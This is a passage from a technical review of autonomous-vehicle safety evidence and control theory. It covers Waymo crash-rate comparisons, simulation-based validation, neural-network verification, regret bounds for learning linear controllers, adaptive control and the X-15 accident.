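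These are Waymo's figures about its own product, but the methods come from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent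 lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

Which car hit the other helps explain why front-to-rear crashes fell least in Waymo's figures. Among the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo cars ran into the car ahead twice, while other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. Better driving by the Waymo car can prevent most crashes into the car ahead, but fewer of those in which another driver hits it from behind.

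For rarer crash types, 50 million miles was too little to show whether Waymo's crash rate was higher or lower than that of human drivers. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. The true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times it.

### How fair is the comparison?

The choice of human baseline makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the third of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, and leave out Waymo crashes that people would probably not have reported.

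Combining the two methods in the way least favourable to Waymo gives a rough lower limit on its advantage. Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across all its areas is 55 per cent below the lower human baseline of 1.49.

Driverless cars also travel empty between trips, so fewer people are at risk. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using crashes from all companies that report to NHTSA. An injury occurred in 28 per cent of driverless crashes, against 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44 per cent when someone was in the driverless car, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. They don't explain why there are fewer crashes, and Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did.

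Another objection is that the average driver is too low a standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes, in discussing Tesla's supervised system, that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety technology. Insurance claims partly address this objection for Waymo. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in the latest generation of cars. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

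Other companies have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo's cars are clearly involved in fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. In the same areas, the human rate was about 2.2 vehicles involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the rate of 1.09 deaths partly because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles.) At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and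 none about a third of the time.

At the same human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, assuming that the rate fits Waymo's present mix of cities. Waymo could show that its own rate is lower if it had had at most one fatal crash, but not if it had had two. Its data page includes any fatal crashes in its count of three crashes with serious injury or worse and doesn't list them separately. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

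Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate plausible, but replaying human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make.

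### Making rare events common in simulation

In a method called importance sampling, a simulator produces dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does, and each crash is given less weight to compensate. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously once in a million miles, and the car under test crashes in 1 per cent of these cases. Its crash rate is one per 100 million miles, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion miles to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator makes the cut-in happen every ten miles, 100 crashes take only 100,000 miles. Because the cut-ins are 100,000 times too frequent, each crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. The estimate is again one per 100 million miles, with an error of about 20 per cent.

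In real traffic, danger can come from more combinations of manoeuvres than engineers can list. To find them, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations for the car under test, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow here because most moments in traffic have no effect on whether a crash happens. Their method removes those moments from the training data.

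The result depends on how well the simulator reproduces real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins really happen once in 200,000 miles, the estimate in the example is five times too low, and more simulated miles won't reveal the error. The simulator also has to reproduce the car's weaknesses, including its perception errors.

Two tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, show how much safety estimates can vary. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation and on a track, and found about one crash in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated one crash in 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate, even though its simulator gave the program perfect information about the surrounding traffic. The two papers also assume different human crash rates.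 Both tests show that the program was unsafe, which is easy to establish when it crashes every few hundred miles. But for a car with a crash rate close to the human rate, a disagreement of this size could change whether it is judged safe.

### Proving that a neural network is safe

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every state in a region, including states that no test has covered. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where a neural network chooses u and outputs u = 0 at x = 0. Suppose a verification program proves that the network's slope is between −1 and −0.5 for all x between −1 and 1. Each step then multiplies x by a factor between 0.2 and 0.7, so every deviation from 0 in this range shrinks by at least 30 per cent. This proves that x² is a Lyapunov function on this range.

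To find such bounds, the program passes a range of inputs through the network and calculates the range of possible outputs at each layer. The calculated range is often too wide. For example, if the program can only prove that the slope is between −1 and −0.1, the factor could be as high as 1.1, and the proof fails even if the network is stable. The program can then divide the region into smaller pieces and check each one, but this method is also subject to the curse of dimensionality.

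Published proofs have therefore mostly covered small networks and systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. In 2024 Lujie Yang and colleagues verified neural controllers together with Lyapunov functions for several simulated machines, including a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. A network that processes a self-driving car's camera images has far more inputs, and nobody can write down exactly which images a street might produce.

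Schoellig and colleagues list a less demanding approach, which is to train a network to imitate model predictive control (MPC). If the MPC is designed to tolerate small errors in its actions, engineers only have to show that the network's error stays within that tolerance. The guarantee still depends on the model that MPC uses.

### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can also leave the learned policy unverified and add a simpler controller that they can verify. In the Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, a complex controller runs the machine, but a monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which the simple controller can recover. Like the safety filters described earlier, this limits how much of the system needs a proof.

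It can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the learned policy needs a takeover at most once in 10,000 hours, and a takeover fails at most once in 100,000 attempts. The machine then fails at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a takeover would establish the first rate with 95 per cent confidence, and 300,000 test takeovers without a failure would establish the second with the same confidence. Both bounds would then hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

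This calculation is valid only if the test takeovers resemble the real ones. Suppose one real takeover in 1,000 follows a camera fault that also makes the simple controller fail. The machine would fail about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as intended. The monitor and the simple controller should therefore share as few sensors and as little software as possible with the learned policy.

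### Software updates and new places

The rule of three assumes that the failure rate stays constant throughout the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A software update can change the system, and a move to a new city can change how it is used.

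Waymo's crash figures combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for each. They show how the fleet has performed on average, but the latest release could be better or worse. Waymo assesses each release separately before using it on the road. Waymo (2026) reported that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, one release would have to stay in use for 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles.

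Suppose an update adds a fault that appears once in a million miles and kills someone in one case out of ten. The fault alone would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers, and driving with the old software could not have revealed it. But the fleet would encounter the fault about four times a week, so engineers who examine near misses might find it within days. If they waited for the death rate to change, people would die in the meantime.

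A new place can add hazards that are rare in the old data. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Its Atlanta results are some evidence that its safety carries over to a new city. In the first 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 94 per cent fewer airbag crashes and 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and both differences were statistically significant. They had no crashes with serious injuries, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers over the same distance. But human drivers would also have a 30 per cent chance of having none.

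## How fast can a controller learn an unknown system while running it?

A controller sometimes has to learn how a machine behaves while it is already in charge of it. The simplest version of this problem is a linear system whose coefficients are unknown but never change, with a single run and no resets. For one state variable,

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance with variance 1. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, and each step costs x² + u². An engineer who knew both values would choose a gain of 0.79 and pay 1.95 per step on average. The regret of a learner that starts without them is its extra cost,

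regret(T) = total cost over T steps − 1.95T.

If regret grows in proportion to √T, a run 100 times as long has ten times the regret, so the average regret per step falls to a tenth.

Recht wrote in 2018 that nobody had found a method that was both efficient to run and optimal, even for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). By 2020, researchers had proved that one of the oldest and simplest methods was efficient and, up to logarithmic factors, optimal.

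### Why good control hides the answer

The usual way to identify a linear system is least squares, which means choosing the a and b that minimise

Σ (x(t+1) − ax(t) − bu(t))².

Suppose the controller always applies u = −0.79x. Each step then multiplies the state by a − 0.79b, and the engineer can learn from the data only that this factor is about 0.41. A system with a = 0.80 and b = 0.5 would have the same factor, so she can't tell which of the two systems she has, however long she runs the controller. The difference matters because the second system's best gain is 0.50, and using 0.79 instead raises its control cost by 8 per cent.

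To tell them apart, she needs persistent excitation, which means that over every stretch of a certain length, the recorded pairs of state and action vary in all directions, not only along the line u = −0.79x. The simplest way to do this is to add a random number with variance s² to every action. After N steps, the standard error of b is then about 1/(s√N). With s = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it is 0.1, while the disturbances alone are enough to estimate the factor 0.41 to within about 0.01. But the added noise raises the average cost per step by 2.95s², with s² from the extra action and 1.95s² from the deviations it causes.

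Control theorists recognised this conflict early. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) traces it to Bellman, who proposed treating the controller's uncertainty about the system as part of the state. Dynamic programming would then find the best compromise between steering and experimenting, an approach called dual control. In the example, the state would include x, two estimates, their variances and their covariance. The curse of dimensionality makes this impractical for most systems, so engineers turned to self-tuning regulators, which re-estimate the system as they run and adjust the controller to match. Most of the theory for these regulators describes their behaviour in the limit of infinite time, so it doesn't show how much performance they lose while learning.

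### Four algorithms

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári gave what they believed to be the first regret bound for this problem in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2011). Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data, picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, and applies the best controller for that model. This strategy is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

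Suppose the set contains the two systems above. The one with a = 0.80 has the lower achievable cost, 1.80 instead of 1.95, so the algorithm assumes it is the true system and applies the best gain for it, 0.50. If that guess is wrong, each step multiplies the state by 0.70 instead of the predicted 0.55, and the algorithm soon uses the data to rule the guess out. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than √T. But finding the model in the set with the lowest achievable cost is a non-convex problem with no known efficient algorithm. A machine with 12 state variables and 4 actuators has 192 unknown coefficients, far too many to search on a grid.

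*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean et al., 2018) presented the first algorithm with sublinear regret and a provably polynomial running time. The algorithm adds exploration noise and uses robust control to allow for the remaining error in the model. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) reports that the algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3).

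*Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (Cohen, Koren and Mansour, 2019) made the optimistic method computationally efficient by rewriting its search as a semidefinite programme, a convex problem that computers can solve quickly. The programme solves for the long-run covariance matrix of states and actions, with looser constraints where the model is less certain.

Mania and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence also achieves √T regret. The controller periodically refits the model, computes the LQR gain as if the model were exact, and adds slowly decreasing random noise. Cohen and colleagues called their algorithm the first efficient one with √T regret, but Mania and colleagues credited Mohamad Kazem Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues with an earlier proof for certainty equivalence.

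### Half the error, a quarter of the loss

A controller that ignores the uncertainty in its model can outperform one that allows for it. The table shows what happens in the example when the engineer knows b but designs for the wrong value of a.

| Assumed a | Error | Gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 7.0% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.6% |
| 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 1.175 | 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.1% |

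Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. The error in the gain is roughly proportional to the error in the model, but the cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain hardly matters. For this system, the formula that Mania and colleagues use becomes

extra cost = 2.95(k − 0.79)² / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

For k = 0.70 this gives 0.032, or 1.6 per cent of 1.95. Mania and colleagues prove that, once the model error is small enough, the loss in any controllable linear system shrinks with the square of that error. Dean and colleagues could guarantee only that the robust controller's loss shrinks in proportion to the error.

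This difference accounts for the two regret rates. Exploration noise of variance s² over T steps leaves a squared model error of about 1/(s²T). With certainty equivalence, the loss per step is proportional to this squared error, which adds up to 1/s² over T steps. The noise itself costs Ts². Ignoring constants,

regret ≈ 1/s² + Ts².

The sum is smallest when s² = 1/√T, which gives 2√T. With the robust guarantee, the loss per step is proportional to 1/(s√T), so

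regret ≈ √T/s + Ts².

The two terms are equal when s² = T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of 2T^(2/3). Over a million steps, the estimated regret is 2,000 for certainty equivalence and 20,000 for the robust design.

The calculation treats the final model as if it had been available from the start. In practice the controller can refit its model each time the amount of data doubles, which changes only the constants.

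Certainty equivalence is better only when the model is fairly accurate. Mania and colleagues note that the robust controller's guarantee holds for larger model errors, and that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate, as it did in Recht's data-centre experiment. An engineer with little data should therefore start with a robust design and switch to certainty equivalence once the estimates are good.

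### Can any method do better?

Some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, which is possible in many simpler learning problems with strongly curved costs. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, ruled this out. With d_x state variables and d_u action variables, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows as

√(d_u² d_x T),

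apart from logarithmic factors, and a version of certainty equivalence achieves it. Their proof uses the conflict described above. A controller that acts almost optimally produces almost the same data on a whole family of nearby systems, but these systems have different best gains. To tell them apart, the controller has to deviate from the gain that seems best, and the deviations cost at least as much as the formula states.

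This does not conflict with an older result for a related problem, which penalizes only the variance of the state and not the actions. Matni and colleagues report that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found a logarithmic lower bound for that problem, and that Lai later showed it could be reached. The best gain there is a/b, which cancels the whole deviation in one step. Any other system that produces the same data under this gain has the same ratio a/b, and therefore the same best gain, so the controller doesn't need to tell them apart.

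If b is known in advance, the controller also needs no exploration noise, because the disturbances alone are enough to estimate a. The squared error of that estimate after t steps is then proportional to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over a million steps is about 14, whereas √T is 1,000.

Random exploration works much worse in reinforcement learning problems with separate states than in linear systems. If a reward lies at the end of a corridor of 20 rooms, a program that moves left or right at random has a one in a million chance of going straight there. In a linear system, the same coefficients apply everywhere, so small random actions near the target are enough to learn how the system behaves far from it.

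In this formula, regret also grows faster with the number of actuators than with the number of state variables. Doubling the actuators doubles the regret, while doubling the state variables raises it by 41 per cent. For the machine with 12 state variables and 4 actuators, the formula gives a regret of 14√T, compared with 64√T from the earlier bound by Mania and colleagues.

These bounds describe how regret grows, but they are far too loose to show an engineer how long to test a particular machine. In the one-number system, Simchowitz and Foster's guarantee for the certainty-equivalent controller holds only if the model error is below 0.00065. In the table, an error 300 times as large raises the cost by only 7 per cent. Their bound on the extra cost is about 30,000 times the squared error, while the true multiple for an error in *a* is about 3.

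### Where learning becomes expensive

The algorithms of Cohen and colleagues and of Simchowitz and Foster both start with a controller that already stabilises the system. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because engineers usually know how to stabilise a machine. Without such a controller, deviations can become very large even in a short learning phase. If a is 2, twenty steps without effective control multiply a deviation by about a million. In 2021 Xinyi Chen and Elad Hazan presented an algorithm that can start without a stabilising controller, but the control cost of its initial phase can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

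In 2018 Recht wrote that finding reasonable conditions under which a certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the real system was a great open problem. Simchowitz and Foster give a partial answer. Their algorithm uses the estimated model and a limit on its error to check whether the new controller is safe to use, and keeps the initial controller until the check succeeds. Judging by the figure of 0.00065, it may wait much longer than necessary.

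Some linear systems are hard to learn even with the best algorithm. In 2022 Anastasios Tsiamis and colleagues proved that for certain systems with fewer actuators than state variables, both the regret and the amount of data needed to stabilise the system can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The formula √(d_u² d_x T) does not show this because it omits constants that depend on the system, including the cost of correcting a deviation.

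That cost can grow exponentially with the number of parts an action must pass through before it reaches an unstable one. If each part passes on a tenth of what it receives, every extra part makes the necessary action ten times as large and its quadratic cost a hundred times as large. A bound that looks polynomial in the number of state variables can therefore grow exponentially with that number.

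Mania and colleagues prove that the loss also shrinks with the square of the model error when the controller observes the state only partially and estimates it with a Kalman filter. But this holds only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the system, and Doyle's counterexample shows that the threshold can be arbitrarily small.

In a nonlinear system, data from one region may not show how the system behaves in another. Suppose the dynamics contain an extra term 0.1x³. At x = 0.1 it adds only 0.0001, which is too small to detect among disturbances of size 1, but at x = 3 it adds 2.7. A controller with a target of x = 0 has to move x away from the target to measure this term, and it may then be unable to bring x back.

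Sham Kakade and colleagues proved a √T regret bound in 2020 for nonlinear systems whose unknown part belongs to a known family of functions. But their method restarts the system after every episode and needs a planner that can find the optimal policy for any model. Most machines that learn in a single run have neither restarts nor such a planner.

### Disturbances that follow no known distribution

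The bounds so far assume that disturbances are random and independent of one another. A steady wind is neither. If w is always 1 in the example, the LQR controller lets the state settle at 1.7 and pays 4.6 per step. A controller that also reacts to the previous disturbance,

u(t) = −0.79x(t) − 1.11w(t−1),

pays only 0.96. It can calculate the previous disturbance by comparing the state that its model predicted with the state that occurred.

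Nonstochastic control, introduced by Naman Agarwal and colleagues in 2019, extends this idea to any bounded sequence of disturbances, including one chosen by an adversary. Their controller keeps a fixed stabilising gain and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights it gives to recent disturbances, such as the 1.11 above. The state is linear in these weights, so a convex cost remains convex in them. Adjusting the gain itself would be harder, because a disturbance's effect after i steps contains the factor (1.2 − k)ⁱ, which makes the cost non-convex in k.

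Robust control also allows for arbitrary disturbances, but it is designed in advance for the worst ones, while a nonstochastic controller adapts to those that occur. If the wind starts to alternate in direction, gradient descent can find new weights even if no one described that pattern beforehand.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for a known system under arbitrary disturbances, regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Max Simchowitz showed in 2020 that the same rate is possible for an unknown system if the cost is strongly curved, as it is in LQR. Regret therefore need not grow much faster under arbitrary disturbances than under independent random ones.

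Regret here is measured against the best fixed policy of a certain type, chosen with knowledge of all the disturbances. If every such policy performs badly, a learner can have low regret and still perform badly. This matters most for systems that drift, because a single fixed policy may not suit any part of the run well.

### Did the theory help robotics?

Recht, who had contributed to much of this work, thought in 2020 that it had brought new problems in robotics no closer to a solution. His group had needed new mathematics to prove that certainty equivalence does about as well as any method can on LQR, but engineers had already used it since the mid-1960s, for example to fly satellites. He credited the theory with giving researchers from different fields a common language.

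Theorists can reply that explaining an old practice is useful if the explanation also shows when the practice fails. The guarantees that Matni and colleagues review hold after a finite amount of data and include the size of the remaining error, which a robust design or a safety filter requires as input. The lower bounds show that no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret on the general problem, so researchers can stop looking for one. The theory also supports choosing model-based methods. Matni and colleagues cite a proof that for some linear systems, policy gradient and a standard method for learning value functions need at least *n* times as much data as certainty equivalence, where *n* is the number of state variables.

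The criticism that this work merely confirms old practice applies less to nonstochastic control, which produced new algorithms. But the field doesn't address Recht's point about robotics. The teams whose racing drones beat human champions trained them in simulators and did not rely on regret bounds.

Regret is also an incomplete measure of a robot's performance. If cost is the squared deviation in metres, a regret of 2,000 over a million steps could come from an unnoticeable extra cost of 0.002 at every step or from a single deviation of about 45 metres.

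## How can a policy keep working when its environment changes?

The regret bounds for learning a linear system assume that its coefficients never change, but those of real machines change as they wear out, pick up loads and move into different surroundings. Matni and colleagues trace adaptive control to the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, which had to cope with changes in altitude, speed and flight configuration. Another early use was ship steering, where the controller had to compensate for waves.

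A policy may face a change in the dynamics, which alters what its actions do, or in the task, which alters what the designer wants. If a robot's joints lose friction, its next movement will differ from the one its model predicts, so a controller can detect the change from its own measurements. But those measurements won't show that the owner now wants the robot to carry a tray instead of running, so the controller needs a new target or reward. Adaptive control deals mainly with changed dynamics.

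### Following a reference model

In model-reference adaptive control, or MRAC, the designer first writes down a stable model of how the machine ought to respond to commands. The controller runs this reference model alongside the machine and adjusts its own gains until the two behave alike. Take a machine with one state variable in continuous time,

dx/dt = ax + u,

where the designer doesn't know a. She wants the state to approach a command r smoothly, so she chooses the reference model

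dm/dt = −m + r.

The controller applies u = −kx + r. If k equals a + 1, the machine behaves exactly like the reference model. That such a gain exists is called the matching assumption. The controller can't compute this ideal gain, k\*, because a is unknown, but it can measure the tracking error e = x − m. Subtracting the two equations gives

de/dt = −e − (k − k\*)x.

The first term makes the error die out, and the second feeds in whatever is wrong with the gain. To choose an update for k, the designer writes down a Lyapunov function that covers both errors:

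U = e² + (k − k\*)²/γ,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Its rate of change is

dU/dt = −2e² − 2(k − k\*)xe + 2(k − k\*)(dk/dt)/γ.

The update dk/dt = γxe makes the last two terms cancel, which leaves dU/dt = −2e². So U never rises, and the tracking error goes to zero if the command stays bounded. The update uses only x and e, not k\*.

Vernade and colleagues give the same argument for many state variables and note that the update can also be read as gradient descent on the tracking error. In discrete time the cancellation is only approximate, so the proof usually needs small steps or a modified update.

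The gain itself need not converge to k\*. If the command is zero and the machine comes to rest, x and e are both zero and k stops adapting at whatever value it has reached. The controller therefore doesn't need persistent excitation, but it may never fully identify the system.

Suppose a jumps from 1 to 3 when the gain k is at its ideal value k\*. The ideal gain moves from 2 to 4, and U jumps to 4/γ. Since U cannot rise after that, the tracking error never exceeds 2/√γ, which is 2 for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 100. If a keeps drifting, dU/dt has an extra term, −2(k − k\*)(dk\*/dt)/γ, which can be positive, so the error may never settle. A larger γ helps here too, so this analysis seems to favour adapting as fast as possible.

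Vernade and colleagues simulate a sudden change in a robot joint that obeys

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω²θ = u,

where θ is the joint's angle and each prime stands for a rate of change. The natural frequency ω is 1 throughout. The damping ratio ζ drops from 10 to 0.1 after 50 seconds, so a joint that moved as if through treacle starts to swing almost freely. The reference model has ω = 10 and ζ = 1, which gives a fast response without overshoot. The controller adjusts three gains, on the command, the angle and the speed.

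Matching the coefficients gives ideal gains of 100 on the command and −99 on the angle, both before and after the change. The ideal gain on the speed goes from 0 to −19.8, because the controller has to supply the damping that the joint has lost. With the old gains, the joint would respond to a new command by swinging back and forth about 1.6 times a second, and the swings would take about 11 cycles to halve in size. In the simulation, the gains change rapidly at 50 seconds and the joint continues to follow its command. But this system has no disturbances, and its equations have exactly the form that the controller was designed for.

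### The X-15 crash

An update law adds a second feedback loop around the policy's own, and this second loop can also become unstable. The best-known accident of this kind involved the X-15, an experimental rocket plane flown between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive flight controller, the MH-96.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes the MH-96, an adaptive controller flown on one of the three X-15 aircraft. It multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rotation rates by a variable gain. A filter detected oscillations in the controller's output at about half a cycle a second, the frequency at which engineers expected instability to appear. The controller lowered the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as possible without visible instability.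 Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with conventional controllers, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed most.

The rule can choose a gain that is stable in thin air but unstable in dense air. Let x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t) with u = −kx, where x is the deviation, k is the gain and b is the effect of the control surfaces. The loop is stable when bk is between 0.2 and 2.2. In thin air b might be 0.1, so the gain can climb to 22 before the loop becomes unstable. If the aircraft then falls into dense air and b rises to 1, a gain of 20 multiplies each deviation by −18.8. The controller has to detect the oscillation and lower the gain before the aircraft breaks.

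On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft to about 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight from NASA's records in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its flight path, apparently without Adams noticing. It entered a spin near Mach 5 and came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

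Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from these oscillations. The MH-96 was already known to oscillate at or near its maximum gain, and they think that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control, but he seems to have forgotten. They also blame the untested probe, a display that showed different quantities in two modes, and ground controllers who kept telling him that he looked good. The adaptive controller therefore removed what chance there was of surviving the accident, although it did not start it. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller had lost its crew.

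In 2008 Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a modern adaptive controller that had a Lyapunov proof and allowed for the limits of the control surfaces. It recovered from a failure that made a reconstructed MH-96 lose control. Their conclusion that all of the X-15's flights would have been safe with such a design goes too far. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which isn't among the causes that Barshi and colleagues list, and their simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, stress that failures of the electrical power and the instruments also affected the pilot's decisions, and a better update law would not have corrected his display.

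### Why a proof of stability was not enough

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) argued that none of these controllers was safe to use in practice. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the machine's structure, including its relative degree, which is roughly how many stages of integration lie between an action and its effect. But every real machine has fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as vibrations or the lag of a motor.

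Rohrs and colleagues' central point is about the update, which multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the product to get a gain, and multiplies that gain by the signal again. If the signal and the error contain oscillations of the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, and the integral then grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. For example, if x = sin t, e = 0.1 sin t and γ = 1, with t in seconds, the product averages 0.05 and the gain rises by 3 every minute. In terms of the small-gain condition, the update has infinite gain. Rohrs and colleagues show that such oscillations can come from the command or from a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant one. They mention mains hum, which causes only small errors in an ordinary linear loop when the hum is small, but can destroy stability in an adaptive loop.

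The earlier example shows how slowly the trouble can build up. Let a = 1 and the target be zero, and suppose the sensor reads 0.1 too high. The measured error settles at a size of 0.1/(k − 1), which is never exactly zero, so the update keeps raising the gain:

dk/dt = 0.01γ/(k − 1)².

The gain grows roughly as the cube root of time. This is harmless in the designer's model, where any gain above 1 is stable. But if the machine has a 0.1-second delay that the model leaves out, it becomes unstable at a gain of about 15. With γ = 1, the controller works well for about 26 hours and then fails. With γ = 100, which cut the tracking error after a sudden change by a factor of ten, it fails after about 15 minutes.

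When Rohrs and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in 1985, the editor noted that it had stirred discussion among adaptive control researchers for years. Much of the later work modifies the update law.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. In the example, a dead zone of 0.05 stops the gain at 3, because the measured error then falls within the dead zone. But the controller never corrects errors that small.

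Projection keeps the parameters within a range fixed in advance. An upper limit of 10 would keep the loop stable here, but the designer must know a range that contains a suitable gain for every condition the machine will operate in. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines whose states can all be measured.

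Normalisation prevents large signals from making an update overshoot. Suppose a discrete update changes the gain by 0.1xe, where x is the signal and e is the error. Its effect on the next error is proportional to x², so it removes 10 per cent of the error when x = 1, but when x = 5 it overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large with the opposite sign. Dividing the update by 1 + x² keeps the correction below 10 per cent of the error, however large the signal is.

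A 2021 timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society lists guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive systems among the latest milestones. Vernade and colleagues note that projection and a related method called leakage keep the parameters bounded but can leave an error of unknown size. They cite a 2025 design by Iasson Karafyllis and Miroslav Krstic that makes this error as small as the designer likes, however uncertain the parameters are.

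### Training for many conditions at once

Reinforcement learning researchers can prepare a policy for change during training. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass or motor strength in each training episode, and the policy learns to do well on average across these values. The policy doesn't change after training, so this method resembles robust control more than adaptive control.

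How well a fixed policy works depends on how widely the environment can vary. In the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), with the usual cost x² + u², suppose a can be anything from 0.9 to 1.5. At either end of this range, a fixed gain of 0.84 gives a cost about 15 per cent above the minimum for that value of a. If the range widens to 0.9 to 2.7, only gains between 1.7 and 1.9 keep the system stable for every a in the range. A gain of 1.8 then gives a cost 15 times the minimum at the lower end and three times the minimum at the upper end.

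A policy with memory doesn't have to rely on a single gain, because it can infer the current conditions from recent experience. If there are no disturbances, after a single step it can work out the value of *a* from the old state, the action and the new state. Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues presented in 2021 for a four-legged robot, builds on this idea. The policy first trains in simulation, where it receives a short numerical summary of the true conditions, such as friction and payload. A second network then learns, also in simulation, to estimate that summary from the robot's recent states and actions. On the real robot, the policy uses this estimate in place of the true summary.

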